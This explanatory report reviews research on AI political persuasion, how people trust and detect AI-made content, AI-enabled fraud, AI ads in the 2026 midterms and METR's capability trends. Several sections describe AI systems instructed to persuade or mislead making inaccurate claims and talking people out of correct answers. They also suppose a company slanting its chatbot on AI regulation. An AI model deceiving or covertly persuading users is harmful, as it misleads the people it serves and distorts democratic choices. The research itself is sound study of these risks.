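Over the year, the slanted chatbot shifts heavy users' views twice as much as light users', although each conversation shifts them only a third as much. The texting campaign shifts light users' views three times as much as heavy users', because it reaches everyone equally. Such campaigns are realistic. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle and that some reportedly use AI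 to hold the conversations. They also note that how often people see digital content usually varies far more than how persuasive each item is. The number of conversations therefore matters at least as much as people's resistance to them.

The totals in the example are not forecasts, because they assume that shifts in opinion can be added together. People who already agree have little room to move, and opinions drift back after they shift.

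### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a statement on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. People who had these conversations ended up, on average, 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Those who had disagreed at first moved 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

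Models persuaded people mostly with facts, or at least with claims that sounded like facts. Models told to present facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than telling them simply to be persuasive.

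When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

A model's size mattered less than its training. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to about nine, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need a leading company's best system or its permission to be this persuasive.

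Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues found a similar result in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), which tested chatbots on voters' opinions of candidates. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang report in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) that tailoring looked like the most effective strategy in the first three experiments but made no clear difference in a fourth, which included untailored conversations for comparison. Limits on companies' use of personal data would therefore do little to prevent this kind of persuasion.

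### AI compared with expert persuaders

In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. The table shows the average shift in opinion, relative to people who chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
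| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During their coaching, they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. No human persuader was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI was on average.

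The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the AI had to write replies of human length at human speed, its claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could not tell which persuaders were making false claims, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

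Most of the persuasive effect of talking to AI faded. In a 2025 experiment, people who had talked to GPT-4o kept 36% to 42% of the shift a month later. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their participants again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that chance could explain. If the effect had kept fading at the first month's rate, almost nothing would have been left after ten months (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). Most of the loss therefore seems to come early, and a small part of the shift seems to last, as far as the two experiments can be compared.

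Fading reduces both groups' totals in the invented example, but it changes the ratio between them only if one group forgets faster. Because of fading, a conversation in the week before a vote would have several times the effect of one in the spring. All these figures come from paid volunteers who sat through a whole conversation (a median of 14 minutes in the 2026 political experiments), and few people would do that with a campaign's chatbot in their own time.

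### Who moves further

AI's persuasive advantage over humans seems larger among people who know less about an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of their participants, including demographic, political and psychological ones, changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. Only two did. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy (8.7 points against 3.7) and among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 against 5.4). Age and education could still affect how easily people are persuaded, because a trait that makes people equally more open to AI and human persuaders would not change the AI's lead.

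In two sets of experiments, one by Lin and colleagues, people who distrusted AI were persuaded less when they talked to it (cited in Orchinik and Rand, 2026, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*). If heavy use builds trust, it could therefore make people easier to persuade.

Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 British adults, 45% of whom used chatbots daily. Participants read about a fictional city's flood barrier, decided whether to approve the budget that experts recommended, and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. Frequent users trusted the assistant more, both in judging it competent and in feeling comfortable relying on it. But these two kinds of trust went with opposite results. People who judged the assistant more competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt more comfortable with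 it lost less. Multiplying the standardized coefficients gives the relation between use and persuasion that runs through trust:

(0.250 × 0.196) + (0.247 × −0.200) ≈ 0

In this experiment, frequent users trusted the AI more without being any easier to persuade.

Participants who said they were more familiar with AI terms considered the AI assistant less competent, yet were more likely to be persuaded by it to reject the budget. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its advice. Overall, 54% to 60% of those who first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. But every participant talked to an assistant that opposed the budget, so some might have changed their minds anyway.

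### Education, age and familiarity

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) has the most detailed breakdown by type of person, but it tested trust rather than political opinion. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 test questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong. The number of people at each level of familiarity with AI is estimated from the number of ratings.

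| Group | People | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in correct answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 38 | 4.37 | 4.63 | 0.26 |
| Some college | 73 | 4.54 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 52 | 4.38 | 4.94 | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 35 | 4.38 | 4.97 | 0.59 |
| Slightly familiar with AI | about 17 | 4.31 | 4.97 | 0.66 |
| Moderately familiar | about 104 | 4.44 | 4.79 | 0.35 |
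| Very familiar | about 78 | 4.46 | 4.81 | 0.35 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that less educated people are more vulnerable, but trust in wrong answers was nearly the same at every education level in the table. Graduates differed because they trusted correct answers more, so education seems to have helped people recognize good answers rather than reject bad ones.

The two large groups, which differed in their familiarity with AI, showed no visible difference. People only slightly familiar with AI distinguished right from wrong answers best, but there were few of them. The study also describes complete novices as especially trusting and experts as especially cautious, based on roughly one novice and five experts. Its significance tests treat every answer as coming from a different person, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

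Younger participants were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones, while those aged 25 to 64 trusted them about half a point less. The gap was 1.07 points among people 65 and older, but there were only five of them. Age may not be the cause, because the researchers recruited both at a university and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, so many of the youngest participants were probably students and the older ones experienced online workers.

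People who already had strong trust in AI rated wrong answers higher than other groups did (4.61), even though they also distinguished most clearly between wrong and correct answers (5.78).

### When experience protects people

Experience could protect users by teaching them when a chatbot is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that it does so only if people learn the right answers. In their largest experiment, 420 students answered questions on science, logic and probability. About half of them then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, while the others saw only a short hint from it. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of. The table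 shows how often it persuaded the students who talked to it.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

Students who weren't shown the correct answers followed an assistant about as often when it had always been wrong as when it had always been right, and the ten-point difference could be due to chance. Seeing the answers protected students from the bad assistant but made the good one more able to mislead them. When students knew it had always been right, it talked 67% of them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% when they didn't know this. The margin of error on that difference is about 19 points.

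Heavy users get uneven feedback on a chatbot's answers. A programmer finds out within seconds whether its code runs, and a cook finds out by dinner whether its recipe works, but users get no comparable check on its arguments about immigration or AI regulation. Heavy users may therefore come to trust a chatbot on everyday tasks, with good reason, and carry that trust over to subjects where nothing tests it. This is an extrapolation, because Jones and colleagues did not test political questions.

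Across the experiments, participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered its questions slightly better on their own but were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, as were people who were more confident in a correct answer. An AI arguing for a wrong answer would persuade an estimated 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident.

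### Confidence and knowledge

Heavy users are much more confident about AI than other people, but they know little more about it. The Rutgers survey compared daily users with all adults, a group that includes them. Without the daily users (27% of the sample), the share who say they understand the basics of how AI works and the average score on the knowledge test come to about

confidence: (59 − 0.27 × 82) / 0.73 ≈ 50%

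test score: (48 − 0.27 × 49) / 0.73 ≈ 48%

Daily users are 32 points ahead of everyone else in confidence but about one point ahead in knowledge. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that use "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge." But confident people may be more willing to use AI every day, and careless respondents may have said that they both use AI daily and understand it.

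Frequent users did slightly better on another test. YouGov found in April 2026 that 41% of daily AI users knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the technology behind chatbots), compared with 34% of the public. The gap between age groups was much larger, with 60% of Gen Z answering correctly and 18% of Baby Boomers. Since daily users are younger than average, their lead may have little to do with how often they use AI.

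Confident users might check AI answers less often, but the available evidence does not settle this. The Washington AI Network reported that, in a single week in May 2026, more than a quarter of American adults acted on an AI answer without checking it. Only 18% of adults in that poll used AI several times a day, so even if all of them acted on an unchecked answer, at least 7% of adults must have done so while using AI less often.

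### A warning that reduces persuasion

Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to protect people from being persuaded. In Jones and colleagues' experiment comparing AI with human advisors, 94% of those who talked to an AI correctly identified it afterwards. Yet the AI persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisors. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

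Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them works better. Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans each talked to a model that tried to change their mind about a political issue. Some first read a short warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%).

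This figure probably overstates the warning's effect. The warning reduced the shift in opinion by an average of 2.1 points, compared with a shift of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. The two results differ because opinions moved much more in some parts of the experiments than in others, and the percentage calculation gives most weight to the parts with the most precise estimates. Both averages in points have wide margins of error. The warning, which was a few sentences long, probably removed between a quarter and a half of the shift.

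Some participants in the second experiment also read which side the AI would argue for, but this protected them no better than the general warning. Trust in generative AI overall fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. A warning could therefore make people more careful about political arguments without making them distrust AI in general, though Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it makes people resist accurate information. They measured opinions straight after the conversation, so it is unclear whether a warning still works a month after someone reads it.

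The harder problem is warning people before the conversation. A campaign that uses AI to change minds has no reason to warn them, and the company that runs a chatbot may not want to tell customers that its product could be manipulating them.

### Asking chatbots about politics, including AI policy

Hackenburg and colleagues note that people already ask chatbots about politics and that these conversations can influence their views. They warn that the companies behind the most persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models promote, even if everyone had equal access to those systems.

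AI regulation is a special case because the rules would bind the companies whose chatbots answer voters' questions about it. A voter who asks whether a testing law would hold back medical research may be asking a chatbot made by a company that is lobbying on that law. The experiments show that a slanted chatbot could persuade users and that most would not notice the slant, but they do not show that any company slants its chatbot on this subject.

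A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that every daily chatbot user in the United States, about a quarter of adults, had one conversation about AI regulation as persuasive as those in the 2026 experiments. Average agreement among all adults would move by

0.25 × 12.9 ≈ 3.2 points on the day

0.25 × 1.9 ≈ 0.5 points ten months later

That is too little to overturn the large majority who want more regulation, but it could decide a close vote on a bill or ballot measure if the conversations took place shortly beforehand. The real effect would probably be smaller, because most people would ask a question or two and move on. But a slanted chatbot could influence people again whenever the subject came up, and heavy users would be exposed most often.

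Users who caught such a chatbot making false claims might not suspect that the errors were deliberate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants whose assistant had been wrong four times in a row recognized that it was unreliable. But they rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead.

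## Who is fooled by AI-made content and scams

People who never use AI can avoid slanted chatbots, but they still encounter AI-made text, pictures, videos and voices in television advertisements, text messages and phone calls. How much of this material a person encounters depends little on how much they use AI, so if heavy users are safer than non-users, it is mostly because they are better at recognizing it.

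### What it takes to spot a fake

To recognize a fake, a person has to suspect it, know what current fakes look or sound like, and have enough time and detail to check. Using AI tools might teach people what to look for. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot sees, over months, hundreds of examples that they know are AI-written. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned to resist a bad assistant only when they found out the right answers. People who come across AI text online seldom find out who wrote it.

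Someone who calls everything fake will catch every fake, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error:

accuracy = (share of fakes caught + share of real items accepted) / 2

Guessing scores 50% on this measure, and so does calling everything fake.

### Practice with AI writing

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine freelancers to read articles, half by journalists and half by AI models working from the same headlines. Four never used chatbots or used them only for tasks other than writing. They identified 57% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o but also mislabeled about 52% of the human articles as AI-made, no better than guessing. The other five often used chatbots for writing. They identified 93% and mislabeled only 3% of the human articles, for an accuracy of 95%.

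The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more grammatically than machines, though machines are the more grammatical writers. The frequent AI users knew which words and sentence patterns the models overused. Both groups were confident in their judgments, averaging 4.0 out of 5 among the inexperienced readers and 4.4 among the frequent users.

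Russell and colleagues then gave the five frequent users harder material. The second column of the table averages their individual scores.

| Source of the AI articles | Caught by the average frequent user | Caught by a majority of the five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 97% |
| o1-pro, instructed to sound human | 74% | 100% |

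The majority vote of the five frequent users got only one of 300 articles wrong, but people usually read alone. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, then OpenAI's newest model, and none of those o1-pro wrote to sound human. That reader had treated informal writing as a sign of a human author, and o1-pro could write informally. The other four still caught 93% or more on average. Because there were only five readers, the share of frequent users whom o1-pro would fool could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

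The sample has another weakness. One of the first five recruits scored almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more people with a similar background, and all four did well. That supports the link between experience and skill, but people who edit for a living may already have been unusually careful readers before chatbots existed.

It is unclear whether frequent users can still recognize text from the models of 2026. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news text from six families of models and found that people could not tell AI text from human writing, whatever the model's size. People more familiar with fake news did somewhat better, but that familiarity is different from writing with a chatbot every week. The result therefore matches the performance of Russell's inexperienced readers and is little evidence about frequent users. AI prose still seems to have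 recognizable marks. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested AI systems on 36,427 documents and found that the best general models rivaled specialized detection software at telling AI prose from human prose. A person could in principle learn the same marks, but they change with each new model.

### Pictures and voices

People's accuracy in telling AI images from real photographs varies widely between studies. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult examples and found that 165 people got 54% right and improved little when they tried again. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognized 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. Depending on the AI image, between 32% and 99% of people recognized it, so the choice of pictures can matter more than the choice of people. Comparisons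 between age groups or levels of experience therefore make sense only within one study.

*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the best comparison by age. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits, some real and some generated by ChatGPT or Google's Imagen 3. They got 85% right on average. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users, or about 24 points over 40 years, and by 0.23 points per year among computer users. A larger screen may help, but few older participants used a computer, and those who did may have been unusually skilled.

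*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalyzed the same data, separating two things that accuracy combines. Sensitivity is how well a person tells real portraits from AI-generated ones, with 0 meaning not at all. It fell from 2.33 among people in their twenties to 0.87 among those in their sixties, who got about 66% right. Bias is a tendency to answer "real" or "AI" when unsure, and there was almost none at any age. Older people accepted about a third of the fakes and rejected about a third of the real faces, so they made more mistakes in both directions but were not more inclined to believe what they saw.

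Less experience with AI explains little of this decline. Among phone users, people with more exposure to AI were more accurate (a correlation of 0.25). Kim and Kim estimated how much of the effect of age runs through exposure, through confidence in spotting AI, and through neither. In standardized units these came to −0.026, −0.085 and −0.397, so exposure accounts for

0.026 / (0.026 + 0.085 + 0.397) ≈ 5%

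of the decline. Even if exposure fully causes this part, giving older people the same contact with AI as younger people would leave about 95% of the age gap. Confidence has a larger share, but participants rated it after judging the portraits, so it may partly reflect how easy they had found the task. Eyesight, screen size and familiarity with digital photographs in general could explain much of the rest.

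People who can't tell whether a portrait is fake can ask an AI system, and heavy users of AI are more likely to think of doing so. By August 2026, the best models were better than young adults at spotting fake portraits. But the models' confidence was a less reliable sign of whether they were right than the young adults' confidence was, so a confident answer from a chatbot may still be wrong.

There is less evidence on voices. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country experiment in which people often did no better than chance at identifying AI-made images, audio and text. This result does not show whether experience with AI helps. Writing with a chatbot gives no practice at hearing a cloned voice, and on a phone call the sound is poor and the listener has little time to judge it. A scammer who imitates a frightened grandchild also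 counts on the victim not stopping to listen for flaws.

### Fraud by age

Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025. The table combines IC3's totals with figures for older people reported by HousingWire.

| Type of crime, 2025 | Losses, all ages | Losses, age 60 and over | Older people's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $7.75 billion | 37% |
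| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $3.52 billion | 41% |
| Tech and customer support scams | $2.1 billion | $1.04 billion | 50% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $929 million | $584 million | 63% |

People in their thirties and forties reported losing $4.6 billion, according to AARP, an American organization for older people. Older people filed only about a fifth of all complaints, though they make up roughly 30% of American adults, but their average loss was $38,500, compared with about $16,000 for everyone else. Scammers may take more from older people because they have retirement savings, and the figures fit this explanation at least as well as the idea that older people are easier to fool. Some victims never report the crime, and nobody knows how that varies with age.

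In 2025 the FBI for the first time gave a separate total for complaints that mention AI. PPC Land reports 22,364 of them, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. The FBI describes scammers using AI to make fake profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

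This total does not show the victims' ages, and the totals by age do not show which scams used AI. Joining them would mislead anyway, because a complaint mentions AI only if the victim noticed it:

complaints mentioning AI = frauds using AI × share of victims who notice and report it

Suppose AI scams fool equal numbers of younger and older people, but 40% of the younger victims realize that AI was involved and only 20% of the older ones do. The young would then appear to suffer twice as much AI fraud. A crime is less likely to be counted when the fake is better or the victim is less experienced. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the $893 million a floor. The true figure could still be lower, since some victims may blame AI for a human impostor's work or mention it because the bait was a fake investment in an AI company.

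Losses among older people rose 59% in a year, from about $4.9 billion to $7.8 billion. Even if older people had borne all $0.89 billion of the losses in the AI complaints, and had lost nothing to AI in 2024, recognized AI fraud would explain only about 31% of the $2.88 billion rise. AI may have contributed much more without victims noticing, but these figures can't measure that.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

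Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made ads in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to an article from the journalism institute Poynter cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The total covers AI-made ads on any subject and is separate from the AI companies' own election spending.

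The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI-made political ads by May and 164 by early September. By October 11 it had counted 220 videos, more than 70% of which did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The true share of undisclosed ads is probably higher, because the group's staff find the ads partly by searching for disclaimers, which makes ads that disclose AI easier to find (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). An ad without a disclaimer is not necessarily deceptive, because the count includes ads that used AI only in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake.

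Other ads were plainly deceptive. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a speech he never gave. Another ad showed Representative Thomas Massie in an invented romantic scene with two Democrats. Massie warned that the ad could mislead older voters (McLaughlin, 2026, *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans*). Older people watch more television than younger people, and they were the worst at recognizing fake faces in Kim and Kim's test.

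Nobody has good evidence on whether these ads changed votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that Talarico won although he was among the most deepfaked candidates. Massie lost, but neither result is strong evidence of the ads' effect, because Talarico might have won by more without the fake and Massie might have lost anyway. The party that paid for most of the AI ads did badly nationally, but it could have done so even if its ads had helped slightly. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them, ideally by choosing at random who sees them.

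Experiments at Utah Valley University suggest that deepfakes can persuade about as well as real media, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If that holds for campaign ads, AI would mainly give campaigns cheaper ads and footage of events that never happened. Campaigns also seem to risk little by using AI to deceive voters. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans. Participants disliked deceptive uses of AI most, but parties that deceived voters this way suffered no significant drop in favorability.

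Campaigns also use AI for more than video ads. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on the websites, emails and posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, and candidates rarely disclosed it. Most of it is presumably ordinary campaign prose that misleads nobody about facts, though an inexperienced reader would take it for the candidate's own words.

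### Disbelieving what is real

People who know that fakes exist can also reject true material. PolitiFact recounts that in the run-up to the 2024 election, Donald Trump falsely said that a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters were AI-made. The more fakes people have heard of, the more plausible such false denials sound, a benefit to politicians that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything.

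The clearest evidence on who makes this mistake comes from an experiment with intelligence analysts, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026). Before any training, analysts who rarely used generative AI wrongly called 40.5% of real images fake, compared with 18.5% among daily users. Overall accuracy differed much less, at 68% among rare users and 72% among frequent or daily ones. If half the images were real, the accuracy formula gives the share of fakes that each group caught:

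rare users: 2 × 68.4 − 59.5 ≈ 77%

frequent or daily users: 2 × 72.4 − 81.5 ≈ 63%

The calculation is rough because it applies the daily users' error rate to everyone who used AI often. The difference between the two results is also within the margin of error. Still, there is no sign that experienced analysts caught more fakes, and their advantage seems to have come from trusting real pictures.

Daily users' lower rate of mistaking real images for fakes matters more in ordinary life than in a test, because most pictures people see are real. If 5 of every 100 images were fake and people rejected every image they suspected, someone with the rare users' error rate would reject about 38 of the 95 real ones, and someone with the daily users' rate would reject about 18. Both would reject far more real images than fake ones.

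Russell's readers showed the same pattern with text. Those without practice wrongly accused half of the human writers of using AI, while frequent users accused hardly any. Awareness without practice could well make disbelief worse, since people who expect fakes but cannot recognize them must rely mostly on general suspicion. But none of these experiments compared people who knew about fakes with people who did not. All participants knew that some items were AI-made, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be when scrolling through the news. And in Kim and Kim's data, older people had less exposure to AI but were not especially likely to answer "AI".

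Training may not help the people who need it most. A short course raised accuracy by 7.2 points among intelligence analysts who used AI frequently or daily. Among those who rarely used it, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which could be due to chance. Intelligence analysts are wary by profession, so other people might be less skeptical to begin with.

Mistaking real content for fake could directly weaken demand for AI safety law. Evidence of an AI accident would probably reach the public as documents, screenshots or recordings, and a company that wanted to deny the accident could call them fake.

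### Whether labels help people with little experience

In principle, labels should help people inexperienced with AI most, because frequent users may recognize a synthetic video without a label. KSL, citing the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports that 31 American states had laws on deepfakes in political communications by April 2026, and that most of these laws exempted material that carried a disclosure.

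Viewers learn very little from a missing label. If 10 of every 100 ads are AI-made and 3 of those 10 carry a label, about the share that the Wesleyan Media Project found, then 7 of the 97 unlabeled ads are AI-made. That is 7.2%, not much below the 10% for all ads. A viewer who assumes that unlabeled ads are real will be wrong about most of the AI-made ones. People who cannot judge the picture themselves are the most likely to rely on that assumption.

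State laws have not done much to change this. They mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in states with such laws produced no less AI content overall than other candidates, though modestly less in federal races. The comparison did not measure whether candidates labeled deceptive content, so it may miss some effects of the laws.

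Even a label that viewers notice may not undo the ad's effect, just as labels did not make written messages less persuasive. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters who recognize an ad as AI-made may still absorb its false claims. Voters can learn from a label how an ad was made, but not whether the candidate really said the words, which is what they need to know.

Labels would therefore be more useful to inexperienced people if they were compulsory, easy to see and specific about what was invented. These studies did not test whether such labels would work better for non-users than for heavy users. Labels don't help against fraud, because scammers don't label their work. The better defenses against fraud don't require anyone to recognize a fake. A woman who gets a panicked call that sounds like her grandson can hang up and ring him back on his usual number. This protects her however good the cloned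 voice was, and it requires no experience of AI.

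## When AI improves faster than people gain experience of it

Most lessons people learn about AI go out of date because the systems change faster than the public's experience of them. Some lessons last longer. For example, calling a grandson back on his usual number will guard against voice-cloning scams however good the clones become. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for METR, reports that the length of software task AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Microsoft estimates that the share of the world's working-age population using AI grows by one or two percentage points a quarter.

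### What the two speeds measure

METR gives AI models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's researchers find it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b × (log₂ t − log₂ H)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, H is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. One of the method's creators explains in a January note for METR (2026) that a five-hour horizon means a model can replace about five hours of human work, usually in much less time, not that it can work alone for five hours. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at up to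 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

Microsoft's figure counts people, and one percentage point of it is about 53 million of them. To compare such different quantities, one can work out how long each takes to double:

doubling time = months × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

The table applies this to figures from Microsoft and from Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026).

| What is growing | Change | Time to double |
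|---|---|---|
| Completed GitHub pull requests associated with AI agents | 83,000 to 2.3 million in 10 months | 2 months |
| Length of software task AI can complete | METR's trend | 3.6 months |
| All code uploads to GitHub | 213 million to 380 million a quarter in a year | 14 months |
| Share of South Koreans using AI | 25.9% to 40.6% in about 13 months | 21 months |
| Share of Americans who have heard a lot about chatbots | 28% to 44% in 18 months | 28 months |
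| Share of working-age people using AI, worldwide | 15.1% to 18.8% in about 13 months | 43 months |

The number of AI users takes about twelve times as long to double as the time horizon. This is partly because a share of 18.8% can double only twice without exceeding 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. But programmers' use of agents (top row), measured by output rather than by number of users, has grown faster than the agents' abilities, which suggests that people can take up AI very quickly where it saves them a lot of work.

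Doublings of AI's time horizon do not always reflect equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, so the doublings since early 2025 are easier to compare.

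The horizons of individual models are imprecise, but the speed of growth is better established. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the same error k multiplies every horizon, it cancels out of the growth factor:

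(k × H₂) / (k × H₁) = H₂ / H₁

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did.

The biggest reason for caution is that METR measures software work, and most people use AI for something else. In the January note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to read a computer screen. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark extrapolations with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.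 These ratios do not apply to METR's direct measurements, because Naam is criticizing extrapolation from other benchmarks. Still, a doubling every 3.6 months is probably much faster than the improvement an office worker notices. Software ability matters a great deal for safety even so, because it determines how well AI can break into computers and help build its successors.

### Judging AI by the version one tried

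If a person's idea of AI comes from the last strong system they used, METR's trend gives a rough measure of how outdated it is. The best system m months after they used it can handle software tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long as that one could, which is about three times as long after six months and ten times after a year.

Even specialists find it hard to keep up with AI's progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest software horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from 5, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR changed its tasks in between.

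The public has a much vaguer picture. When Pew asked Americans in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Agents were not a separate category among the answers given by at least 3%. The share who had heard a lot about AI rose only from 47% to 48% over the previous year, while the systems improved several times over.

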